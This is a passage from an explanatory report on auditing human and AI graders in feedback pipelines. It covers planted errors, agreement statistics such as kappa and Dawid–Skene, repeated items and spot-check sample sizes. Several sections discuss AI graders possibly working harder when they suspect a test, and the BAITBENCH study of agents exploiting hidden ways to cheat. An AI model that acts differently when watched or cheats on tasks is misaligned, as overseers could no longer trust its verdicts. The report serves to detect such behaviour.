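Every planted error needs a clean copy, which the grader should judge separately. Ghafouri scores graders by the difference between two rates:

Δ = share of faulty copies flagged − share of clean copies flagged.

A grader that flags everything catches every planted error, but its Δ is zero. When Ghafouri's graders saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and did no better than chance at telling faulty runs from correct ones. When they saw the full record of each run, their Δ rose to 0.75.

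A useless change to a grader can look like an improvement if false alarms aren't counted. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), an AI grader looked for errors in answers that should have followed a source text. Without the source, it found 61% of the errors and raised 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer. With the wrong source, it found 76% but raised 20.9 false alarms. With the right source, it found 92% and raised 7.5. Even a low false-alarm rate matters when errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs were faulty, only a quarter of the strongest grader's warnings would be right.

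Clean copies can also rule out particular shortcuts. Shah and colleagues included answers that correctly cited an old standard at a date before its replacement existed. In their pilot, one open model flagged almost every old citation whatever the date, so its catches were not evidence of checking. They also counted a catch only when the grader gave the right reason. This matters because Gemini reported problems in 22 of 48 correct answers that cited the newer standard, but an outdated standard was never one of them.

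Some of the clean copies should contain harmless edits, such as fields in a different order, to check that the grader isn't reacting to the editing itself. Harmless edits are a weak test on their own, since a grader that never changes its verdict will pass. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.945 for keeping a verdict after a harmless edit, but only 0.319 for changing it after a small edit that altered the meaning.

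Planted errors should be plausible. In the first two rounds of their experiment, Parekh and colleagues found that Gemini caught nine of 12 absurd phrases but only six of 12 misspellings and six of 12 reversed claims. These samples are small, and "dolphin choir" made up 37 of the 60 absurd phrases in the full test, so a model could do well by looking for that one phrase. Litvak had to discard a first set of errors because the models found them too easily. Errors should also be consistent with the rest of the material. When Ghafouri multiplied a drug dose by ten, the agent's summary changed to match, so that graders could not catch the error just by noticing that two numbers differed.

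Some of the planted errors should be omissions. Besides Litvak's seven, there is work by Fox and colleagues, cited by Ghafouri, in which AI graders of clinical notes noticed added or altered content but did little better than chance on missing content. Some omissions are easier to catch. Ghafouri's graders caught 95% of cases where an agent ordered treatment without first looking up the laboratory result, probably because the task made clear that the lookup had to come first. A missing caveat in a chatbot's answer is harder to notice, because nothing in the answer shows that it should be there.

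The auditor should also plant errors at different positions and in documents of different lengths. Suppose a grader uses only the first ten pages of a 40-page report. It can catch every error planted on page one, but at most a quarter of errors spread evenly through the report. If a grader catches an error in a short document but misses the same error deep in a long one, it probably isn't using the whole document. If it misses the error everywhere, it probably doesn't recognise it. The auditor should paste the text into the prompt instead of sending a link, so that a failed download can't be mistaken for careless checking.

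### Does a grader check harder when it suspects a test?

Planted errors measure ordinary checking only if the grader treats them as ordinary work. Suppose the grader misses 10% of errors when it suspects a test and 50% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test on 60% of planted errors but only 5% of real ones, it will miss 26% of the planted errors and 48% of the real ones.

There seems to be no published experiment on whether AI graders behave this way. The same doubt applies to people. Gull and colleagues gave human experts a separate set of 20 planted errors, and the experts rejected them in all 60 readings, but they knew that some of the items were planted.

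How often models say they suspect a test depends on the model and the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found no sign of suspicion in about 97% of answers from small open Qwen models, but this result is a poor guide to the strongest models. A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. Test awareness is especially hard to study in graders because evaluation is their job. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used an AI model to look for signs of test awareness in another model's reasoning, and warns that ordinary reasoning about how to assess an answer can look like such a sign.

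An owner can check whether a grader could try harder by running the same planted errors twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with an added sentence announcing a test. If the grader catches more errors the second time without raising more false alarms, it was working below its ability the first time. The comparison doesn't show how often the grader suspects a test when nobody has announced one.

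A partial remedy is to build tests from real past failures. In the example pipeline, the expert panel's 250 spot checks should find about six bad labels that the AI grader had passed. The owner can put these back into later batches, with the corrected versions as clean copies. These items look like ordinary work because they came from it, but they accumulate slowly, and the collection will lack any errors that the experts also missed. A model may also recognise old items if they were in its training data.

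Real errors can also be harder to catch than planted ones. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) tested their AI grader, Sauron, on both. It detected 97% of the failures they had planted in records of AI agents' work. On the larger part of TRAIL, a collection of real agent runs with marked errors, it located 73% of the errors and correctly identified both the location and type of only 44%. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because locating and classifying an error is harder than noticing that one exists.

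### Verdicts with evidence that software can check

Owners can also make the grader support its verdict with evidence that software can check, the simplest being an exact quotation. Parekh and colleagues point out that a text search would have rejected Gemini's invented findings, because the quoted phrases did not appear in the papers. But a quotation can't show that the grader read the rest of the document, and a grader that reports no errors has nothing to quote. The owner can partly address this by asking for a quotation to support each requirement that the grader marks as met.

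In rough outline, Sauron uses one model to search the agent's files and action log and make specific claims, such as "the savings goal is $20,000", each with a pointer to its source. Software looks up the source and checks exact values. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate model call that receives only the claim and the passage. The system accepts a verdict only if the verified claims support it, and marks a requirement as unmet if there isn't enough evidence.

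Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 637 pairs of faulty and clean runs. It flagged 97% of the faulty runs and 2% of the clean ones. Of two rival graders with access to the full log, one flagged 84% of the faulty runs and 13% of the clean ones, and the other flagged 74% and 7%. Sauron's accuracy depended more on access to the log than on the step that verifies its claims. On a smaller set of tasks, removing access to the log lowered F1, a score between 0 and 1 that reflects both misses and false alarms, by 0.15. Removing the verification step lowered F1 by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%.

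In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks an agent's work by running tests. One model turns the task into a list of conditions without access to the agent's account of its work. Other models propose a test for each condition, run it and review the result. Ordinary software then determines the verdict, and a test that crashes never counts as a pass. The team used the system to choose the best of five attempts at computer tasks. On the 36 tasks where some attempts had succeeded and others had failed, it chose a successful one 30 times, compared with 24 for a grader that used the same model to score written records. Ties may inflate this result, because the system got credit if any of the choices it tied for first had succeeded.

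The advantage of executed tests is that anyone can repeat them. In one case, the system tried 4,083 inputs on a program that had received full marks from the benchmark's own tests, and found one where the program's answer broke the task's stated requirement. In its six failures, the system twice approved a bad attempt after relying on files the attempt had produced, twice rejected a good attempt by reading an instruction too literally, and twice couldn't run the decisive test. Tasks took about ten times as long when an agent used the system while working.

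Simple rules can help at much lower cost. Ghafouri's rule-based checker caught 71% of the planted errors, a majority vote of the six AI graders caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. The majority vote caught all the wrong medical codes, which the checker missed entirely. The checker caught 70% of the misreported values, compared with 35% for the majority vote.

An AI grader that is asked for evidence can still ignore it when giving a verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines cases in which AI graders gave a one-sided verdict on mixed evidence. In most of them, the grader had just listed evidence against its own verdict. Software should therefore check both that the evidence exists and that the verdict follows from it.

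Much of the work in a feedback pipeline involves judgments that can't be proved correct. A grader can show that a date is wrong by quoting it and pointing to the correct one, but no test can prove that one answer has a friendlier tone than another.

### How auditing an AI grader differs from auditing a person

A careless labeller in the example pipeline can spoil at most 1,000 labels, but the AI grader checks all 100,000, so any weakness it has can affect the whole dataset. Some weaknesses are specific. MedGemma, a model trained for medical work, missed four of nine tenfold drug overdoses in Ghafouri's main test, while the other five graders missed none. Running more copies of MedGemma would repeat the fault, and adding other models helps only if they make different mistakes.

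AI graders can also change while keeping the same name. Several of the model names in Litvak's experiment refer to whatever version the provider currently offers, and the two commercial tools don't give a version number. A miss rate measured in June may not apply in July. Owners should use fixed versions where providers offer them and repeat the planted-error test after every change of model or instructions. If a tool doesn't give a version number, they have to repeat the test on a schedule.

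Repeating a test is much easier with a model than with a person. A person who sees a clean copy after a faulty one may remember the faulty copy and spot the difference, but a model in a fresh session has no memory of it. Repetition is also cheap, as the best system in Litvak's experiment cost about 30 cents per paper. But asking a model the same thing again adds little. Litvak ran the papers through the models three times and found no additional errors, and Ghafouri's graders gave the same verdict 93.4% of the time. The money is better spent on new planted errors. For the example pipeline, a full test with the 200 reversed labels and their 200 originals takes 400 gradings, or 0.4% of the AI grader's normal workload.

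## What does agreement between graders show about effort?

Agreement statistics, unlike gold questions and planted errors, don't require anyone to know the right answer. The owner gives the same items to two or more graders and counts how often their verdicts match, on the theory that people who do the work will mostly agree. In the example pipeline, each comparison goes to only one labeller, so the owner would have to pay for additional labels on some of them. Sending 2,000 of the comparisons to three labellers instead of one takes 4,000 extra answers, as many as the forty gold questions did, but no expert judgements.

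### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same label. Suppose two labellers judge the same 100 comparisons.

| | Second labeller chose A | Second labeller chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labeller chose A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First labeller chose B | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 35 = 80 comparisons, or 80%. Some of those matches would have happened even if neither had read anything. The first labeller chose A 60% of the time and the second 50%. If their choices had nothing to do with each other, both would choose A on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of items and both would choose B on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, which makes 50% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

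κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level, and negative for anything worse.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

The observed disagreement, Dₒ, is 0.20. The expected disagreement, Dₑ, is the disagreement we would expect if all 200 labels were shuffled and dealt out in pairs. There are 110 As and 90 Bs, so Dₑ = (2 × 110 × 90) / (200 × 199) = 0.497, and alpha is also 0.60. With two graders and unordered labels, the two measures nearly always match. Alpha is more flexible because it allows any number of graders, missing labels, and ratings where a gap of four points should count more than a gap of one.

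In a simple case, kappa measures effort well. Suppose every comparison has a right answer, which is equally likely to be A or B, and two labellers with accuracies a and b make unrelated mistakes. Then

κ = (2a − 1)(2b − 1).

Two careful labellers who are each right 90% of the time have a kappa of 0.64. If one of them guesses half the time, and so is right only 70% of the time, their kappa falls to 0.32. If one labels by tossing a coin, their kappa is zero, however accurate the other is.

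When comparisons have no right answer, agreement between graders is no longer evidence of effort. If careful graders split 55 to 45 on every comparison, two of them will agree 50.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.01, which is about what two people tossing coins would get.

Real preference data falls in between. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students on a graduate course judge 720 comparisons between chatbot answers, with two students judging each one. The students had an hour of training but deliberately vague instructions about what "quality" meant. The two students gave the same verdict (A, B or no preference) on 59% of the comparisons, with a kappa of 0.40, and picked opposite answers on 19%. Kappa rose to 0.64 after the researchers removed the items with the widest disagreement, which was bound to raise it.

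The same students also rated each answer separately. Most items that caused strong disagreement in one format did not in the other, so an owner can't assume a comparison is a close call just because two people once disagreed about it.

### When almost everything is acceptable

Reviewers usually face material that is mostly fine. Suppose 95% of items are acceptable, and two reviewers each approve a random 95% without opening any. Both approve 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the items and both flag 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%. That is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is zero.

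Low kappa doesn't prove that reviewers are shirking. The table compares this pair with two reviewers who do the work and whose mistakes are unrelated. Each misses 30% of bad items and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, the same rates as the AI grader in the first example.

| Reviewers | Share of items that are bad | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve 95% at random | 5% | 90.5% | 0.00 |
| Do the work | 5% | 88.9% | 0.27 |
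| Do the work | 50% | 74.3% | 0.45 |

The pair that does nothing agrees more often than the pair that works. The working pair's kappa also falls from 0.45 to 0.27 solely because bad items are rarer, so an owner can't fairly compare kappas from batches with different shares of bad items.

Statisticians call this the prevalence problem or the kappa paradox, and it can be extreme. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts reasoning from court judgments, two sets of ratings for the form of a summary were identical 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. But kappa was −0.11, because nearly all the ratings fell into one category.

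*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percentage agreement alongside kappa and alpha because one label often dominates in safety grading. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for its deliberately lopsided samples and instead uses percentage agreement, PABAK, and Gwet's AC1. For two labels, PABAK is 2pₒ − 1. AC1 subtracts less for chance agreement when one label is very common.

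These alternatives are reasonable for showing that verdicts are repeatable, but poor for detecting shirking. The random approvers in the table would score 0.81 on PABAK and 0.90 on AC1, higher than the 0.78 and 0.87 for the reviewers who did the work. The auditor would learn more from the flagged items alone. When one working reviewer flags an item, the other also flags it 33% of the time, compared with 5% for the random approvers.

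### Two shirkers who both pick the longer answer

Correcting agreement for chance doesn't help when labellers who skip the work take the same shortcut. Suppose two labellers pick the longer answer without reading either, except when they slip, on 2% of items. Suppose also that the longer answer is better in 60% of comparisons, and that careful labellers are right 90% of the time regardless of length.

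| Pair | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two careful labellers | 82% | 0.64 |
| Two who pick the longer answer | 96% | 0.92 |
| One of each | 58% | 0.15 |

The two shirkers have by far the highest kappa, although each is right only about 60% of the time. If they shared a batch with one careful labeller, a rule that dismisses whoever disagrees most with the others would remove the careful one.

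Length may no longer be the most likely shortcut for AI graders. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 models as judges and found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the judge's choice, though they used only one set of instructions. But any other shortcut that depends on the item, such as preferring a confident tone or asking the same chatbot, would also produce agreement without effort if both graders used it. Always clicking A is easier to spot, because if both labellers do it, chance agreement is 100% and kappa can't be calculated.

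High kappa therefore shows that both graders' labels depend on something about the items. This rules out independent coin-tossing and random approval, but the something could be the quality of the answers, their length or a chatbot's opinion. (A scheme that pays graders for agreeing has to deal with the same ambiguity.)

Low kappa has even more possible causes. One grader may be guessing, or both may be careful but have different tastes, different standards or unclear instructions. Kappa can also be low because bad items are rare. To narrow this down, the auditor can compare each grader with several others and separate the easy items from the close calls. A grader who matches the others on 90% of easy comparisons and 55% of close ones probably disagrees sincerely, while one who matches them half the time on both is probably guessing.

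### Estimating error rates without known answers

With at least three graders, the pattern of agreement can reveal each one's accuracy. Suppose the kappas for three labellers are 0.64 for the first and second, 0.32 for the first and third, and 0.32 for the second and third. Write x for 2a − 1, which is 0 for a coin-tosser and 1 for someone who is always right. By the earlier formula, each kappa is the product of two labellers' x values, so

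x₁ = √(0.64 × 0.32 / 0.32) = 0.8.

The first labeller's accuracy is therefore 90%. The same calculation, which doesn't require knowing any of the right answers, gives 90% for the second and 70% for the third.

Dawid and Skene published a more general method in 1979. It handles any number of graders and labels, and graders who make one kind of mistake more than another, such as a reviewer who rarely flags anything. For reviewers who pass or flag items, it works as follows:

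1. Guess the correct label for each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as true and estimate each reviewer's miss rate and false-alarm rate, along with the overall share of bad items.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each item is good or bad.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting an item with a 72% chance of being good as 0.72 of a good item, until the numbers stop changing.

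Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. The probability that an item's true label is k is proportional to

πₖ × θ₁(k) × θ₂(k) × θ₃(k) × …,

where πₖ is the share of items with true label k, and θⱼ(k) is the probability that reviewer j would give the label they gave if k were true. For example, suppose good and bad items are equally common and three reviewers are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time. The first passes an item and the other two flag it. The product is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108 if the item is good and 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042 if it is bad. The item therefore has a 72% chance of being good, and the best reviewer outvotes the other two.

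The labels would fit equally well if every reviewer were usually wrong and all the answers were reversed. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which uses the method to rank AI verdicts by their risk of error, resolves this ambiguity by choosing the version that matches the majority vote on most items.

The method also assumes that, for a given true label, one labeller's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Otherwise, multiplying the probabilities in step 3 is wrong. Shirkers who share a shortcut break this assumption. The two who pick the longer answer have a kappa of 0.92 with each other, and each has a kappa of 0.15 with their careful colleague. The three-labeller calculation then treats the longer answer as the right one, so it gives the shirkers an accuracy of 98% and the careful labeller 58%. The true figures are about 60% and 90%.

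AI graders can break the assumption too, since different models often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. The 1,000 pairs were divided equally among those on which 100 people had disagreed a little, moderately and a lot. Combining the models' answers with the Dawid–Skene method matched the human majority on 70.7% of pairs, slightly below the 72.0% from a simple majority vote. Even when all nine models agreed, they matched the human majority only 90.9% of the time.

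Most later versions of the method still assume independence, according to *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), which instead models AI judges' tendency to vote together. Gold questions are a simpler safeguard. On 40 of them, the careful labeller should get about 36 right and each shirker about 24, provided the longer answer is correct no more often than in ordinary work.

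### Asking the same person twice

An owner can also repeat an item and see whether the labeller gives the same answer. This avoids penalising unusual taste, because it compares the labeller's answer only with their own earlier one.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose the method for preference data and give a formula for the chance of matching answers:

½ + η(1 − δ)/2.

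Here η is the share of items the labeller judges carefully; they answer the rest by coin toss. δ measures how inconsistent a careful labeller's answers are, from 0 if they always repeat their choice to 1 if they match no more often than chance. With δ at 0.1, a labeller who judges every item carefully gives the same answer to a repeated item 95% of the time, compared with 72.5% for one who guesses on half the items and 50% for one who guesses on all of them. If passing requires at least 16 matches on 20 repeated items, nearly all fully careful labellers would pass, along with 32% of those who guess on half the items and fewer than 1% of those who guess on all of them.

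The formula assumes that someone who was careful the first time will be careful again. A labeller who decides afresh each time and skips half the items would match only about 61% of the time, so an auditor using the formula would conclude that they skip three-quarters of them.

The main argument for repetition is that expert checks require many items when comparisons are close. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that on three of the four preference datasets they examined, even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 expert-checked labels per person to reliably distinguish a careful labeller from a less careful one. The fourth dataset had mostly clear comparisons and needed far fewer. The researchers point out that a company that could afford so many expert checks could hire the experts to do the labelling.

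A repetition test can use fewer items only if careful people give stable answers, which is most doubtful for close calls. If careful labellers repeat just 75% of their choices, 59% of them would fail the 20-item test above.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found such instability in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. They examined 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical answer to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as cases where the person probably had no real preference to report, and only four as signs of confusion or inattention. These classifications were their own judgements about why people changed their scores. Because they selected the cases for being inconsistent, the figures don't show how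 often such inconsistency occurs. The findings still suggest leaving greetings and other trivial exchanges out of a repetition test.

The scheme is cheap. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues calculate that if five people each label 2,000 items at 50 cents an item, repeating 5% of the items adds 500 labels and $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, each separated from the original by at least 20 other items or, preferably, shown in a different session. In the example pipeline, repeating 5% would give each of the 100 labellers 50 repeats, which is more than enough to identify those who answer by tossing a coin.

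Repeating items catches only shirkers whose answers vary. Someone who always picks the longer answer will be consistent, as will a saboteur who always picks the worse one. A labeller who pastes everything into a chatbot will usually get the same verdict twice, and one who recognises the repeated items can copy the earlier answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people who have misunderstood the instructions can also be perfectly consistent.

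Changing the item slightly helps with some of these. Swapping the two answers exposes a labeller who always clicks the first one. To expose someone who goes by length, the owner can pad the shorter answer with harmless text until it is longer than the other.

Consistency across repeated gradings is even less informative for AI graders, since a model can repeat the same bias almost perfectly. Among the 21 models that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 0.95 for giving the same verdicts on repeated runs. Yet both noticeably favoured answers in one position, scoring 0.19 and 0.13 on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 0.5 (always choosing the same position).

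### How well do AI graders agree with people?

Norman and colleagues report that AI judges with about 85% agreement with experts on MT-Bench, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, have a kappa of only about 0.48. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but that correction can't explain all of the drop, because 85% agreement on two equally common answers gives a kappa of 0.70. Part of the gap probably comes from ties, since the percentage leaves out comparisons that the experts called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them. Anyone reporting both figures should calculate them on the same items.

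Two AI graders can also agree with each other more than they agree with people. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents machine-learning tasks that contained a hidden way to cheat. Two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then judged whether the agent had cheated in all 1,258 runs in the experiment. They agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.87.

Agreement varied by task. On a task where cheating was rare, the judges agreed 86.4% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.52. With flagging rates of 12% and 21%, they would have agreed 72% of the time by chance. Prasad and colleagues attribute the disagreements to the judges' different standards for how large an improvement had to be to count as suspicious, which has nothing to do with effort.

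As a check, people labelled 31 runs without seeing the judges' verdicts. The researchers had deliberately concentrated on difficult cases, especially ones where the two judges disagreed, so the results are weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary runs. After they excluded unclear verdicts, 25 cases remained, and each judge matched the human label on 19. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of the 25 cases, but the human label was different on five of those 23. Comparing the two judges would therefore have missed five of each judge's six mismatches with people.

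Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, took a different approach and tested whether an AI grader could replace one of several human reviewers. They used 45 answers to 15 German law exam tasks. For each task, one answer was by a person working without AI, one by a person using AI and one by a model alone. The people had middling expertise in the relevant area of law, and the model answers came from a rotation of stronger and weaker systems. Three of five reviewers graded each answer without knowing who had written it, and the person who had set the task also graded it.

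Careful experts disagreed widely. The highest and lowest of the three blind grades differed by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. The main AI judge, GPT-5.4-mini, had a kappa of 0.60 with the reviewers' average on whether an answer should pass.

The replacement test compares an AI judge with each reviewer to see which comes closer to a reference grade, with a small allowance in the judge's favour. The judge passes if it does at least as well as half the reviewers. On human-written answers, GPT-5.4-mini matched or beat three of the five reviewers, whether the reference was the other reviewers' grades or the task-setter's. On model-written answers, it matched none when the reference was the task-setter's grades. All six AI judges in the study did worse on model-written answers.

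Feedback pipelines mostly grade model-written answers, so the second result matters more to them, but it is far from settled. Only 15 of the answers were model-written, and even for the human-written ones, the plausible range for the share of reviewers matched is 15% to 95%. Each reviewer scored 7 to 21 of the answers in a given test, while the test's designers recommend 50 to 100.

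## How many items must be checked to find a given amount of shirking?

Unlike agreement between graders, spot checks can show how many labels are bad, but each check requires an expert's judgement. The number of checks needed depends on what the pipeline's owner wants to know. In the example pipeline, the expert panel's 250 checks are plenty to show whether any labels are bad, enough to estimate roughly how many, and nearly useless for judging any one labeller.

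### Finding at least one bad label

Suppose a share r of the labels is bad and an auditor picks labels at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − r of being good, so the chance that all n picks are good is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95% sure of finding at least one bad label, the auditor has to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r).

When r is small, n is about 3/r. If the auditor misses 40% of the bad labels they check, each check reveals a bad label with probability 0.6r, so 0.6r replaces r in the formula.

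| Share of labels that are bad | Checks, if the auditor misses nothing | Checks, if the auditor misses 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

Veterinary researchers use the same calculation to argue that a herd is free from infection, as Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*. No sample can prove that the rate is exactly zero, so they choose a low rate they would not want to miss. Their inspectors can miss far more than the auditor in the table. In *Prevalence and distribution of Taenia solium cysticercosis in naturally infected pigs*, a study of tapeworm in India, the researchers assumed that inspection would catch only 38% of infected pigs and calculated that they needed 393 pigs to detect a 2% infection rate. With a perfect test, they would have needed 149.

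If a perfect auditor checks 59 labels and finds no bad ones, the owner can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of labels are bad. But finding one bad label does not show that the rate is above 5%, as *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* points out. *Using Statistical Sampling* (1992), a manual from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, wrongly tells auditors that it does. Even if only 1% of labels were bad, 59 checks would find at least one bad label 45% of the time.

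One bad label is even weaker evidence of shirking. If all 100 labellers in the example pipeline worked carefully and got one label in thirty wrong, 59 checks would find at least one mistake 86% of the time. The formula is most useful for errors that careful people almost never make, such as a quotation that appears nowhere in the source. The owner also has to allow for lucky guesses. If labellers toss a coin on 1% of the labels, only 0.5% of the labels will be bad as a result, and an equal chance of finding one takes 598 checks instead of 299.

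Batch size hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of the batch. To find a 5% bad rate, an auditor needs about 55 checks in a batch of 500, 57 in a batch of 1,000 and 59 in a batch of 100,000. For a 1% rate in a batch of 500, GAO's table gives 225 checks instead of the 299 needed in a very large batch, because the sample covers nearly half the labels.

A rule such as "check 5% of everything" therefore has no statistical basis. When 5% of the labels are bad, the rule gives a 23% chance of finding one in a batch of 100, and a 73% chance in a batch of 500. It requires 5,000 checks in a batch of 100,000, about 85 times as many as needed. Dataset builders use such rules anyway. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) reviewed papers that introduced text datasets and looked at 64 error rates estimated by checking a sample. It found no paper that gave a reason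 for its sample size. Most used a round number, such as 100 or 200, or a percentage, such as 5%.

### Estimating the share of bad labels

Measuring the bad rate takes more checks than finding one bad label. If n random checks find a share p of bad labels, the 95% margin of error is roughly

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

If the panel checks 250 items and finds that 8% are bad, the margin of error is 3.4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 4.6% and 11.4%. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks.

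The formula is unreliable when the sample contains only a few bad labels. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, recommend calculating the interval exactly instead. For five bad labels in 100 checks, the exact interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%, so the true rate could be more than double the estimate. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* advises checking at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller.

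Large samples don't fix careless checking. The creators of TACRED, a dataset about relations between people, places and organisations, checked 300 examples and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Other researchers later inspected the whole dataset and found that 23.9% were wrong. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* treats this as an argument for larger samples, but a random sample of 300 would almost always have come within about five points of 23.9%. More likely, the first checkers let mistakes through or the later ones had a stricter standard. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a US standard for financial auditors, calls this kind of problem nonsampling risk, because an auditor can examine every item and still miss errors.

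### Why 1,000 checks say little about each labeller

With 1,000 random checks, the owner can estimate the pipeline's 8% bad rate to within 1.7 percentage points. But if those checks are spread evenly over 100 labellers, each labeller gets only ten.

Ten checks are enough to expose a labeller who tosses a coin on every item, because about five of the ten labels will be bad, but not one who guesses on a fifth of the items and works carefully on the rest. About 12.7% of the second labeller's labels are bad, compared with 3.3% for someone who is careful throughout. Ten checks would find no bad labels for about 26% of labellers who guess this often, and at least one bad label for 29% of careful labellers. If one of the ten labels is bad, the labeller's true rate of bad labels could be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

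The owner could instead check 50 labels from each of 20 randomly chosen labellers. The owner would learn much more about those 20 people, but this is a poor way to estimate the bad rate for the whole batch, because most of the bad labels come from ten coin-tossers. Nearly one time in ten, the sample would include none of the coin-tossers, and the estimate would be near 3.3%.

Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the standard correction for this, which he applies to animals in herds. It divides the number of checks by the design effect,

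D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ,

where b is the number of checks per labeller and ρ is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between labellers. In the example pipeline ρ is about 0.27, so with 50 checks per labeller, D is about 14. The 1,000 checks are then worth only about 70 independent ones (slightly more in practice, because 20 labellers are a fifth of the workforce). The penalty applies only when the checks come in bunches. Drawing 1,000 labels at random from the whole batch avoids it, however concentrated the bad work is.

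Studies differ on whether a few workers do most of the shirking. In the study of Prolific workers' ChatGPT histories, a few people accounted for most of the AI-assisted submissions. But *Using Statistical Models for Sample Design of a Reinterview Program* describes a study in which falsification by survey interviewers clustered very little by interviewer, though this result is tentative because the study had only 205 confirmed cases. Mistakes can also cluster by document, because one confusing paragraph may cause several wrong labels. For this reason, Klie and colleagues suggest randomly sampling whole sentences or images instead of single labels within them.

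### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Sometimes the owner doesn't need to know the bad rate, only whether to accept a batch of work or send it back. Acceptance sampling is a method for making that decision. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed it for factory inspection, starting in the 1920s. The owner chooses a bad rate that is acceptable, pₐ, and a higher one that is not, pᵣ. The owner also sets the risk of rejecting an acceptable batch, α, and the risk of accepting an unacceptable one, β. The plan is then to check n labels and accept the batch if at most c of them are bad, using the smallest n for which some c satisfies both

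P(at most c bad, if the rate is pₐ) ≥ 1 − α

P(at most c bad, if the rate is pᵣ) ≤ β.

GAO works through an example with 2,500 questionnaires that clerks had typed into a computer. The auditors want at most a 5% risk of rejecting the batch if 1.75% of the records contain errors, and at most a 10% risk of accepting it if 5.8% do. According to Dodge and Romig's tables, they should check 180 records and accept the batch if six or fewer contain errors. If the true error rate is between 1.75% and 5.8%, the result depends largely on which records happen to be drawn. A batch with errors in 3.5% of its records would pass a little more than half the time.

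The tables list larger samples for larger batches. For up to 100,000 records and a similar acceptable rate, the sample is 955 records and the limit is 27 errors. This is consistent with the earlier point about batch size, because the larger sample makes the test stricter. The error rate at which a batch has only a 10% chance of passing falls from 5.8% to 3.7%.

GAO warns that acceptance sampling assumes a steady stream of similar items from a process under some control. A machine making ball bearings fits that assumption much better than a group of 100 labellers does. If 99 labellers are careful and one decides every item by coin toss, the bad rate for the whole batch rises by only about half a percentage point, so a batch that would have passed without that labeller will usually still pass. To catch shirking, the owner should treat each labeller's work as a separate batch.

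Klie and colleagues simulated several plans on two datasets whose error rates earlier researchers had measured. The plans in the table treat a 1% error rate as acceptable and 3% as unacceptable, with risks of 1% and 10%. Under the sequential plan, the checker examines items one at a time and can stop early.

| Dataset | Share wrong | Estimating the rate to within 1 point | Fixed acceptance plan | Sequential plan, on average |
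|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2003 (names in news text) | 6.4% | 803 to 1,389 | 585 | 92 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2.0% | 992 to 1,993 | 682 | 462 |

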